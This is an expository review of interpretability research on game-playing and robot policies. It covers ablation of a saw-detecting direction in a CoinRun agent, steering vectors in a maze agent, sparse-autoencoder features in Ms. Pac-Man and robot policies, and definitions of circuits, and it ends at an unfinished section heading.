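Other methods attribute actions to parts of the input instead of hidden units. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) does this with a saliency method called SARFA. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the change in an action's probability among features of the game state. Even 32 features have more than four billion combinations, so larger problems need approximations.

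The closest work on CoinRun, an undated and unfinished draft titled *Saliency as causality*, describes an agent with memory and a second neural network that simulates the game. Because the simulator is also a neural network, researchers can calculate gradients through both the game and the agent, and trace an action back to earlier frames. In one example, the character jumps over a saw at the twentieth step. Just before the jump, both the saw's pixels and a direction in the agent's memory that responds to saws contribute to it.

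This kind of evidence would connect a saw feature to an action, but the draft gives only examples and no statistics. The simulated agent also always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from the policy. The researchers made the game easier to simulate by using black backgrounds, which rule out false detections like the one where a crouching character on a mottled background activated the saw direction.

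## Removing a hazard feature and counting the deaths

Attribution can connect a saw response to the critic's prediction or to the preference for jumping, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs that response to survive. Ablation tests this more directly by removing a unit or direction from the network and seeing what changes. The CoinRun researchers removed two of the directions they had found, one for saws and one for enemies moving left. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and counted its deaths by cause.

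### How the edit works

Each direction is a list v of 32 numbers, one for each channel of layer 2b. If a is the activity of the 32 channels at one position, the edit replaces it with

Pa = a − (v · a / |v|²) v

The fraction measures how much of v the activity contains, and the edit subtracts that amount. Written as a matrix,

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and vvᵀ is the 32 by 32 table of products of v's entries. Activity along v becomes zero, and activity at right angles to v stays the same.

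The researchers built this step into the weights of the next layer, 3a. Each filter in that layer covers a 5 by 5 block of cells, and a 32 by 32 matrix of weights connects the two layers at each of the 25 positions. Multiplying all 25 matrices by P makes layer 3a insensitive to v everywhere in the image. The researchers didn't retrain the agent or change any other weights.

If v contained only one channel, the edit would be the same as deleting that channel by setting 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights to zero. The CoinRun directions were nearly single channels. Suppose a layer has only two channels and v = (1, 0.1). If only the first channel is active, at a level of 2, the edit reduces it to 0.02. If only the second is active, also at 2, it keeps 1.98. In both cases the inactive channel ends up at about −0.2, which the unedited network cannot produce because it sets negative activity to zero.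 A more evenly mixed direction would produce larger negative values.

The network also has no connections that skip layers, so information about a saw must pass through layer 2b to reach the later layers.

### What killed the edited agents

This table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause. The last row is a control in which the researchers left the agent unchanged and made the saws invisible.

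| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw direction made deaths on saws about 34 times as common, and no other kind of death increased. Removing the enemy direction made deaths from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common and left saw deaths almost unchanged.

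Each edit therefore serves as a control for the other. If losing any channel in this layer made the agent clumsy, both edits would have increased every kind of death. Deaths on enemies and in chasms also didn't rise after the saw edit, so the saw channel probably doesn't matter mainly because it carries the speed display.

Ablations don't always have such specific effects. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a network that steers a robot holding a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of units and removed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in one direction, whatever the image showed. If the saw channel had likewise been a constant push towards jumping, removing it would have made the CoinRun agent jump less everywhere, not only at saws.

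Smaller side effects could have gone unnoticed. The agent died from causes other than saws in 36 levels before the saw edit and 29 after it, and the number would have had to rise to about 55 to be statistically distinguishable from 36. The researchers also counted only failed levels, so they would have missed an edited agent hesitating more but still reaching the coin.

### Deaths from enemies moving right

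The researchers say that their edits had "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities". This is fair for the saw edit but needs qualifying for the enemy edit. After that edit, the number of levels in which enemies moving right killed the agent rose from 12 to 97. This increase is too large to be due to chance, since an increase of about a dozen would already have been statistically significant.

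The researchers note that enemies can change direction. An enemy might be moving left when the agent needs to react to it, then turn and be moving right when they collide. The death would count under "moving right" even though the agent had missed an enemy moving left. If this accounts for the whole rise in "moving right" deaths, about one in six of the extra enemy deaths (85 of 538) involved an enemy that turned between those two moments. That is plausible for enemies that pace back and forth, but the researchers don't report how often it happened.

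Alternatively, the removed direction may respond weakly to enemies moving right, which would make the edit less targeted than its name suggests. Running the edited agent in a version of the game where enemies never turn around would show which explanation is correct. If deaths from right-moving enemies fell back to about 0.12%, turning would explain the increase.

The study reports no edit for the direction that responds to the agent or to enemies moving right. The results of such an edit would have been harder to interpret, because removing the direction would also remove a response to the agent itself.

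### How blind the edited agent was

The 12.76% figure is hard to interpret on its own. It is about 34 times the original rate, but the edited agent still completed 87% of levels. The control with invisible saws provides the missing comparison, because it shows how often the agent dies on saws when it can't see them at all. The share of full blindness that the edit achieved is

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

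With 10,000 levels per test, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Interpreting the measure adds more uncertainty, because an agent that dies on the first saw never reaches the second, so the percentage of levels lost rises more slowly than the danger from each saw. As a simple correction, converting each death rate d to −ln(1 − d), which adds up across saws if they are independent, lowers the result to about 35%.

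In the control, where the saws were invisible, the agent still completed about 68% of levels. Some of those levels may have had no saws in the way. In others, the agent may have avoided saws without detecting them. It may have jumped over a saw by luck or while clearing a step or a chasm, or learned which kinds of places tend to have saws.

In this control, the number of levels where an enemy killed the agent fell from 28 to 10. Part of the reason must be that an agent killed by a saw can't later die from an enemy. The agent may also have run into some of those enemies while dodging a saw it could see. An edit that makes the agent die early from one hazard can hide harm to its ability to avoid another.

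The researchers report no matching test with invisible enemies, so we can't tell how completely the enemy edit blinded the agent. The 4.69% could be close to the maximum or far below it.

### Other routes for detecting saws

The agent with the saw direction removed did much better than the original agent with invisible saws. The researchers concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting saws. Since all information passes through layer 2b, they must use the activity left there after the edit.

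The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but they couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. This suggests that much of the remaining information about saws is in channels the agent also uses for other things. The direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" may carry some of it. Channels that respond to edges may too, because a saw changes the outline of whatever it stands on. The study doesn't test either possibility.

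The 39% doesn't mean that the saw direction provides 39% of the information about saws. Suppose that an imaginary agent has two saw channels, that each independently responds to 80% of saws, and that the agent jumps if either is active. With both channels it misses 4% of saws, and with one it misses 20%. By the same formula, removing one channel achieves only

(20 − 4) / (100 − 4) ≈ 17%

of full blindness, even though that channel responded to four saws out of five. When channels duplicate each other, removing one understates how much it normally contributes.

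*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* makes the same point with the analogy of an orchestra. If one string player leaves, the others usually cover the loss, but the performance suffers badly if the whole section leaves.

Random-looking groups of units can also be dispensable. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an actor-critic agent on three tasks that involve swinging up or balancing a pole, two of them on a moving cart. They then set between 5% and 90% of the units in one of the actor's two hidden layers to zero. In the cart task that needed only balancing, the agent generally coped with losing up to half the first layer. In both cart tasks, however, its performance dropped sharply when it lost even a small part of the second layer.

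The size of a deletion did not reliably predict the damage. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, removing either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 of the 400 in the first layer made the agent fail. Most other deletions of the same size did little harm. Some improved performance, which Meyes and colleagues attribute to units that had been counteracting each other.

They suggest that some deletions were harmless either because the units did nothing useful or because other units held the same information. Removing the units alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the result is the same in both cases. They also caution that their results may not carry over to other networks, because they studied only one agent on three tasks. They grouped neighbouring units, although the order of units in a layer has no meaning. The CoinRun researchers instead chose a direction for what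 it appeared to detect and predicted which deaths would increase. Removing that direction, which amounted to removing one channel of 32, had the predicted effect.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Units can also interact in ways other than duplication. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed every neuron and every connection from a small network that played Space Invaders, first one at a time and then in many combinations. They had produced the network with an evolutionary algorithm instead of the usual training. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

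Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. But removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, made little difference. The self-connection presumably kept the neuron's other effects in check. Anyone who removed only whole neurons would have concluded that neuron 0 was unimportant. When Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to average each neuron's effect over combinations of removals, neuron 0 ranked as the most important.

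They also found a handful of pairs of units in which removing one disrupted performance and then removing the other restored it. A unit can therefore look necessary only because another unit disrupts performance in its absence. For example, if the saw channel normally suppressed another channel that makes the agent run forward, removing both might restore much of the agent's ability to avoid saws.

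Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that, for this reason, even what neuroscientists call a double dissociation can mislead. In a double dissociation, removing one part harms one ability and removing another part harms a different one, as in the CoinRun results. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network was tiny and played badly, so it provides little evidence of how common such interactions are in a CoinRun agent. But CoinRun researchers could check for them by removing pairs of channels. Layer 2b has 32 channels and therefore only 496 pairs, and the network is small enough to test them all.

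### What a specific loss says about function

Even when removing a part causes one specific failure, that failure doesn't show what the part computed. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a simulation of the type of chip found in early Atari consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game.

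The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", a finding that Jonas and Kording describe as "grossly misleading".

The same objection doesn't quite apply to the CoinRun result, because the researchers had evidence of what their two directions responded to before removing them, whereas Jonas and Kording searched thousands of transistors for any that affected a single game. Still, the result would look the same if the saw channel detected only a small pattern of grey pixels found in no other object. Adding harmless objects with the same pattern would help show whether the channel detects saws or just the pattern.

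### Setting a channel to zero

Ablation can also harm an agent by producing activity that never occurred in training. If a channel is normally active in every frame, setting it to zero gives the later layers an unfamiliar input, and their outputs may get worse for reasons unrelated to the channel's function.

This worry is weaker for a saw channel, because the channel should be near zero whenever no saw is in view, so the later layers have often received a zero from it. When a saw is present, the edit creates an unusual combination in which other channels still respond to the saw's edges but the saw channel is zero. This can't have disrupted the edited agent badly, because it kept its other abilities and still handled most saws.

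A cleaner method would be to delete the saw from the game at each frame and run the network on the altered image. Researchers could then copy the saw channel's activity from the altered image into the original run. The copied values would come from a real scene, and anything else the channel carries, such as the speed display, would stay in place.

Compensation is a separate problem that arises if the agent keeps learning after the edit. *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) describes a controller balancing a pendulum on a cart. After losing part of its network, it recovered by continuing to learn, although its new policy was slightly worse. The CoinRun researchers kept the weights fixed after the edit, so the agent's remaining ability to avoid saws must have come from what the network had already learned. If they had resumed training, the agent might have learned a new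 way to avoid saws, and its death rate would no longer have shown how much it originally relied on the removed direction.

### Adding and subtracting activity in a maze agent

Researchers can also test a feature by adding or subtracting activity while the network runs, without changing its weights. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent controls a mouse in a maze and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5-square region in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

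Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. They recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through the network and subtracted one set from the other:

c = a(with cheese) − a(without cheese)

They then added a multiple of this "cheese vector" to the network's activity at every later step:

a′ = a + αc

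Setting α to −1 at the starting square gives the activity for a maze without cheese. This is no longer guaranteed once the mouse moves, because c still comes from the starting square, but the subtraction worked anyway. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Subtracting random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't just general damage.

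In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but in a few it didn't. Adding the vector (α = 1) had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese. One of the researchers suggested that the network already detects visible cheese perfectly well, so a stronger signal changes nothing. If so, a hazard feature could be important even if adding its vector to frames that already contain the hazard had no effect. Adding the vector where there is no hazard would be more informative.

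Mini and colleagues did a test of this kind. They had found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese, and they set a single activation in one of them to a high value at a position they chose. The mouse often went there, even though there was no cheese. The equivalent for CoinRun would be to activate the saw channel over an empty stretch of ground and see whether the agent jumps. The 2020 study doesn't report this. Its edits only test whether the agent needs the saw direction, so they leave open whether activity in that direction is enough to make it jump.

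The maze agent had redundant features too. In 13 by 13 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each step along the path to the chosen place. It was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese there raised it further, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. As with the invisible saws, comparing the edit with a change to the game itself showed how much the edit had missed.

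They also tried replacing the activity of the 11 channels with activity from a different maze, which avoids unfamiliar values in those channels. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests they carry some other information.

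### Hazards that move across the image

The cheese vector may not be a good model for removing hazard features. It contains a separate number for each channel at each position, so it only removes cheese from one part of the image. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

The cheese stays in one place while the mouse walks around, but a CoinRun saw slides across the image as the character runs past. Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project, had estimated a 70% chance that vector subtraction would work at least as well as the CoinRun saw edit. In early 2023, he lowered the estimate to 40% when he realized that the saw moves across the agent's field of view, then raised it to 60% a few days later because of other results.

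The CoinRun edit avoids this problem by removing the same combination of channels at every position. Researchers could adapt the cheese method to do the same. They could run the network on pairs of frames with and without a saw, find the average difference in each channel at the saw's position, and project out the resulting direction everywhere. This would be a second way to find v, without attribution. If it produced the same direction as the 2020 study, that would be good evidence that the saw direction isn't an artefact of that study's method.

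### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No later study appears to have repeated the hazard edit in CoinRun or another game. The maze experiments used similar methods on a goal rather than a hazard. Bloom's test of disabling an attention head concerned obstacles, but his agent didn't see images. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) includes ablations of attention heads in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. It also points out that slight variations of the same situation are hard to recreate in a changing environment. This is much easier in CoinRun, where researchers can regenerate a level and change one object.

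The numbers for saws and enemies therefore come from one trained network. Another agent trained on the same game might depend on a single saw channel, or have five that can replace each other. This would be easy to check, because the CoinRun researchers released the weights of their original and edited agents, along with agents trained on all 16 Procgen games. BigFish would be a particularly useful next test, since the same fish can be a hazard at one time and food at another. Removing a channel that responds to fish could make the agent die more often, eat less, or both.

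## Responding to a hazard, predicting failure and registering death

Removing the saw direction made the CoinRun agent die on saws far more often, as one would expect if the direction responds to saws. But a network could also contain features that track how likely the agent is to fail from its current position, or features that activate after it dies. Someone watching recordings could call any of these a "danger" feature, because saws, high risk and death usually occur within a few frames of each other.

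### Telling the features apart

A hazard feature should be active whenever the hazard is in view, even if the hazard is harmless at that moment. A risk feature should follow the probability of failure from the current state s:

q(s) = P(failure | s, policy)

The probability of failure depends on the agent as well as the scene, since a weaker agent may die attempting a jump that a good agent always clears. It can also be high when there is no hazard nearby, for example when a Seaquest submarine is deep underwater and nearly out of oxygen. A death feature should be inactive until the agent has died and then activate, whatever the cause of death.

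In a platform game with saws and chasms, the features should behave like this:

| Situation | Hazard feature for saws | Risk feature | Death feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw ahead, easy to jump | Active | Slightly active | Quiet |
| Saw already behind the character | Active | Quiet | Quiet |
| Character falling into a chasm, no saw in view | Quiet | Strongly active | Quiet |
| Character just killed by a saw | Active if the saw is still visible | Strongly active | Active |

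Frames with a saw behind the character distinguish hazard features from risk features, because a hazard is present but poses little risk. Frames in which the character is doomed but still alive distinguish risk features from death features, because only risk features should be active. Frames after a death can't be used for this, since failure is then certain and both should be active. If a game ends at the moment of contact, the agent never receives a frame that shows its own death, so it has no obvious way to learn a death feature.

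Researchers can measure q(s) by saving the state of the game, letting the agent play on from that state many times, and counting the failures. The value function is a less direct measure because it also falls when the goal is far away. A feature that seems to track the agent's prospects may therefore track only the time remaining. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, for example, simple linear predictors could estimate the value from the network's activity. They probably worked by indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on, a number that almost fully determines the value in that game.

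### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Two units can represent five features this way, but the features interfere with each other when several are active at once. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active, as a feature for dying would be.

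A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions. Suppose that h is a list of the activities of a layer's 512 units. A common version of the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈

Here W, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns, each d is a direction in the layer, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current frame. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible:

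minimize ‖h − ĥ‖²

Other versions replace the fixed k with a penalty on the total strength of the active directions. Either way, the autoencoder has to rebuild each frame's activity from a few directions, so it helps if each direction represents something that is either clearly present or absent. The autoencoder is trained without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to by looking at the frames that activate it.

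### A feature for losing the last life

DuPlessie's 2024 student project, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, was apparently the first to apply this method to a deep Q-network. DuPlessie trained a network with fewer than 880,000 parameters on 20,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man. The network receives one frame at a time, has no memory, and chooses a joystick position every fifth frame. It scored 2,227 points on average.

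DuPlessie then recorded the network's 512-unit last hidden layer over another 20,000 games. The autoencoder had 2,048 candidate features and could use 50 of them per frame. About 80% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a test of 1,000 games, though a few may respond to situations that those games didn't include.

That leaves about 410 live features. Since 50 are active in each frame, the average live feature is active in about 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. But a few features that are almost always on could account for the high average, and many live features were active in 0.1% to 10% of frames.

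In the study, feature 55 is active in 1.05% of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discourages turning back. Feature 1410 is active in 2.39% of frames, only when the player is losing its last life, anywhere on the screen. At that point the game plays a death animation and ignores the joystick, so no action can affect the score.

Only one set of weights separates this layer from the nine Q-values, so the direct effect of a feature on the Q-value of action a is easy to calculate:

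change in Q(a) = zⱼ × (wₐ · dⱼ)

where wₐ is the list of weights leading to that action's output. Feature 1410 favours moving up and to the right, which is pointless while the game is ignoring the joystick.

DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept of losing its last life even though this carried no benefit in training. It is true that the feature can't improve the agent's actions during the animation. But it could still help the network learn. Q-learning trains each estimate towards a target,

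r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the frame before a ghost catches the player for the last time, s′ is the start of the death animation. If the network gave the animation a high value, it would also learn to overvalue the frame before it. Recognizing that no more points are coming is therefore part of learning that being caught is costly.

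If feature 1410 registers death, it should lower all nine Q-values towards zero. DuPlessie describes which directions the feature favours, but not whether it lowers all the values together. The preference for up and right might just be a small leftover error, since the correct value of every action is zero after death.

### Death or the death animation

This network has no memory, so it can detect the player's death only from what is on the screen. The simplest explanation is that feature 1410 detects the death animation. Its frequency of 2.39% is consistent with this. In a game of 500 decisions (an invented number), the feature would be active for about 12 decisions, or 60 screen frames, which is about one second.

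However, an animation detector should also be active when the player loses an earlier life, assuming the game draws the same animation each time. If feature 1410 is active only when the player loses the last life, the network must combine the animation with another cue, most likely the display of spare lives. DuPlessie doesn't report how many earlier deaths were checked.

Three edited frames would help to settle this:

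- The death animation with spare lives still on the display.
- Ordinary play with no spare lives.
- The loss of the last life, drawn with a different animation.

A feature that responds to the combination should be inactive in the first two cases. If it is also inactive in the third, it depends on the particular animation. If it is active in the third, it responds to something more general, which might still be some other visual sign that the game is over.

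Feature 1410 is reportedly active only while the life is being lost, so the available description fits a death feature better than a risk feature. A good test would be a frame from the last life in which ghosts have blocked every escape route but haven't yet reached the player. The Seaquest unit is closer to a risk feature, because it was most active just before the submarine exploded for lack of oxygen.

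The evidence for feature 1410 is weak. It comes from one agent, and DuPlessie chose the two features as representative examples from about 410 live ones. DuPlessie reports no hit rates or false-alarm rates for them and didn't remove either one to see how the agent's play would change. Neither feature responds to a ghost, so the study doesn't report a hazard feature.

Sparse autoencoders also have trouble when one concept includes another, as losing a life includes losing the last one. An autoencoder may learn a general feature that is inactive in exactly the cases that a more specific feature covers. Feature 1410 could therefore be one piece of a broader representation of being caught.

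### Twenty-four more agents

In a 2025 follow-up, DuPlessie trained 24 Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own autoencoder. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and 70% to 85% of each autoencoder's features were dead. Earlier work on language models had found that dead and almost-dead features together made up 10% to 50% of all features in some cases.

As its main finding, the follow-up, DuPlessie's (2025) *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, reports that the best agents consistently had 400 to 550 live features. DuPlessie suggests that this may in some sense be the true number for this game and size of network. The fit between score and the number of live features has an R² of 0.33 (p = 0.0146), so that number accounts for about a third of the variation in score. Both values are consistent with a curve with one bend fitted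 to 24 points.

The direction of causation is unclear. A weak agent dies early and sees fewer situations, so its autoencoder has less to represent. Running every network on the same set of recorded frames would remove this difference. DuPlessie also leaves open whether the autoencoders failed to generalize.

The follow-up doesn't settle whether other agents have a feature like 1410. Even a second autoencoder trained on the same agent might not find it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that learned features can vary substantially with the random seed and other training choices. Repeating the search with several seeds would be an easy way to check whether feature 1410 reappears.

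More recent work on game-playing agents hasn't filled the gap. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests an agent's features against concepts from a rule-based game, such as the shape and bucket the agent selects, but none of these concepts is a hazard.

### Predicting failure in robot policies

Most of the 2026 work on sparse features and failure concerns robots. A vision-language-action policy is a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. The two most common in this work, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned mainly by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations, without a reward or a critic. The demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, so these policies were trained on few failures. The failures also rarely involve a hazard. Usually the arm misses or drops an object and runs out of time.

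In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of attempts, and the rest failed by reaching the 520-step limit. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on an early layer, then used the features' average activity over the last 40 steps to predict the outcome.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On attempts held back from training, the predictor scored 0.81 using the sparse features and 0.80 using the layer's raw activity.

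Some of those predictions came after the robot was already stuck. To separate predicting failure from registering it, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and ran the policy four more times from each. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state from which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%, which with four runs means that none succeeded. Before that point, the sparse features scored 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79).

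The features may simply identify which task the robot is doing, rather than signal risk. They could easily do so, because each task has its own objects and layout. The success rate varied from 12% on the hardest task to 80% on the easiest. With these rates, a predictor given only the task would score about 0.70 over the 500 attempts. Rogers and colleagues compare their predictor with a baseline that receives no input, which can't rule out this explanation, but comparing failures with successes on the same task would.

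The same problem affects individual features. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 attempts in which it was most active and counted the failures. Four features had 29 failures out of 30, but for three of them all 30 attempts came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot fails that task 88% of the time, so 30 attempts chosen at random would include about 26 failures. With 2,048 features, some could reach 29 by luck. A feature that merely recognized the moka pots could look like a failure predictor, just as a saw detector could look like a risk feature in a game where most deaths involve saws.

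The fourth, feature 480, is more convincing because the attempts in which it was most active came from four tasks. Its activity rose sharply and stayed high while the robot remained almost still near the object it was supposed to move. This seems more like registering that the robot is stuck than predicting that it will get stuck. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers of the outcome, not causes of it, and they didn't test whether changing the features changes what the robot does.

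### Detecting failure after it begins

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) concentrated on features whose meaning they could check. They named a feature only if its concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and if the name also held in new episodes. But a feature needed to be active in only 5% of the cases of its concept, so a named feature could still miss most of them.

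Ahmed and colleagues' failure detector used only these named features. On π0.5 in simulation it had an AUROC of 0.991, about the same as a detector that used all of the layers' activity (0.988). It caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, but its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began. On OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the best version's alarms came before the failure began. The detector was trained on the part of each failed attempt after the failure began, so it learned mainly to recognize failures already under way.

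Their tests on a physical robot support this interpretation. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. The main detector's AUROC fell to 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, neither clearly better than guessing. The smaller number of attempts doesn't explain the drop, because the OpenVLA detector still reached 0.86 to 1.00 when the researchers limited it to equally few attempts.

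*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that learns from the steps before a failure, on the grounds that later steps would teach it to recognize attempts that have already failed instead of ones that are about to. The same precaution would be useful in games, where a detector trained on whole episodes could score well by recognizing the death animation.

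### Whether changing the features changes the outcome

Ahmed and colleagues also forced named movement features to high values while the robot was running. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%, and forcing other features or random directions had little effect. In π0.5, forcing a feature that accurately predicted movement in one direction pushed the arm the opposite way, reducing the share of steps in the predicted direction from 36% to 6%. A game feature that is active just before every jump could likewise discourage jumping when forced to a high value.

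In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed, one at a time, features whose activity changed at recurring moments in the arm's path, such as a grasp or release. In OpenVLA, removing one of the top five features reduced success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random live feature left it at 68.7%. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, removing a top-ranked feature cut success from about 96% to between 0% and 15% with each of three ranking methods. These features clearly matter, but such a general collapse reveals little about what they represent. The CoinRun edits were more informative because the researchers counted deaths by cause.

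Jin and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can miss activity that the policy needs. When they replaced the activity of OpenVLA's first layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the robot never succeeded, even though the reconstruction captured 91% of the variance. Their edits therefore kept whatever the autoencoder had missed:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

where D(z) is the reconstruction from the original feature strengths and D(z′) is the one from the edited strengths. DuPlessie's 2024 study doesn't report how well the Ms. Pac-Man agent plays from reconstructed activity.

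The largest improvement came from retraining. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robots that close the gripper on nothing and then continue as if they had picked up an object. They found features that were more active in these attempts than in successes or other failures. They then retrained OpenVLA and π0.5 to suppress these features and strengthen others associated with success.

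The share of attempts with this error fell by 21.7 percentage points on average, and task success rose by 22.1 points. The retrained policies kept 89% of the behaviours that had worked before. These figures combine the effects of suppressing one set of features and strengthening another, so they don't show what either change did alone. The suppressed features don't clearly fit any of the three types. They are active after a failed grasp, like a feature that registers failure, but the robot behaves as if the grasp hadn't failed.

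### What carries over to agents trained by reward

The robot results provide little evidence about which features a game-playing agent has. A reward-trained agent fails many times during training, and actor-critic methods train the critic to predict future reward, so a risk signal is expected in such an agent. An imitation-trained robot would have to develop one without any training signal for failure. Some of the robot features may also respond to unfamiliar scenes, since failed attempts take the robot into situations that the demonstrations rarely show.

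The methods carry over to CoinRun better, and some would be easier to use there. Researchers could save 1,000 game states, half with a saw in view, and replay each one 100 times instead of four to measure the risk of death. They could then check whether activation along the saw direction correlates more strongly with the presence of a saw or with that risk.

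## From a hazard feature to an avoidance circuit

The CoinRun agent relies on its saw direction to stay alive, but this doesn't explain how the pixels of a saw activate that direction or how its activity leads to a jump. Explaining the whole path from image to action requires identifying the units involved and the connections between them. Researchers call such a set of units and connections a circuit.

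### What counts as a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are units or directions. Each edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers, and the network's weights set its strength. In a convolutional network, each edge is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two nodes.

In the CoinRun agent, the edge from the saw direction v in layer 2b to channel j in layer 3a is the grid

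wⱼ(δ) = Σᵢ vᵢ Wᵢⱼ(δ)

where Wᵢⱼ(δ) is the weight from channel i to channel j at relative position δ, and v has length 1. A large positive number on the right side of the grid would mean that a saw just to the right excites channel j. Only 32 of these grids lead out of the saw direction, so a person could look at all of them.

Olah and colleagues found that such grids can be interpretable. In a network that classifies photographs, the weights of one unit made it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom, which is a reasonable way to detect a car. They also argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

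*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit more coarsely, as a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour and whose nodes are whole components, mainly attention heads. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model, finishes a sentence that names two people and then has one of them give something to the other, whose name is the correct last word. Defining a circuit by its behaviour suits hazard avoidance better, because a set of units that recognizes saws but never affects an action would be a circuit under the first definition but not an avoidance circuit.

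A claim about a saw-avoidance circuit therefore has to specify four things:

- **Inputs:** pairs of frames that are identical except that one has a saw in the character's path.
- **Units:** a list of units or directions in each layer, with the connections between them.
- **Action:** jumping, by any of the outputs that make the character jump.
- **Measure:** how much the saw raises the log odds of a jump.

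If P(x) is the probability of jumping in frame x, the measure is the average over all the pairs of

ℓ(frame with saw) − ℓ(frame without saw), where ℓ(x) = log [P(x) / (1 − P(x))]

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

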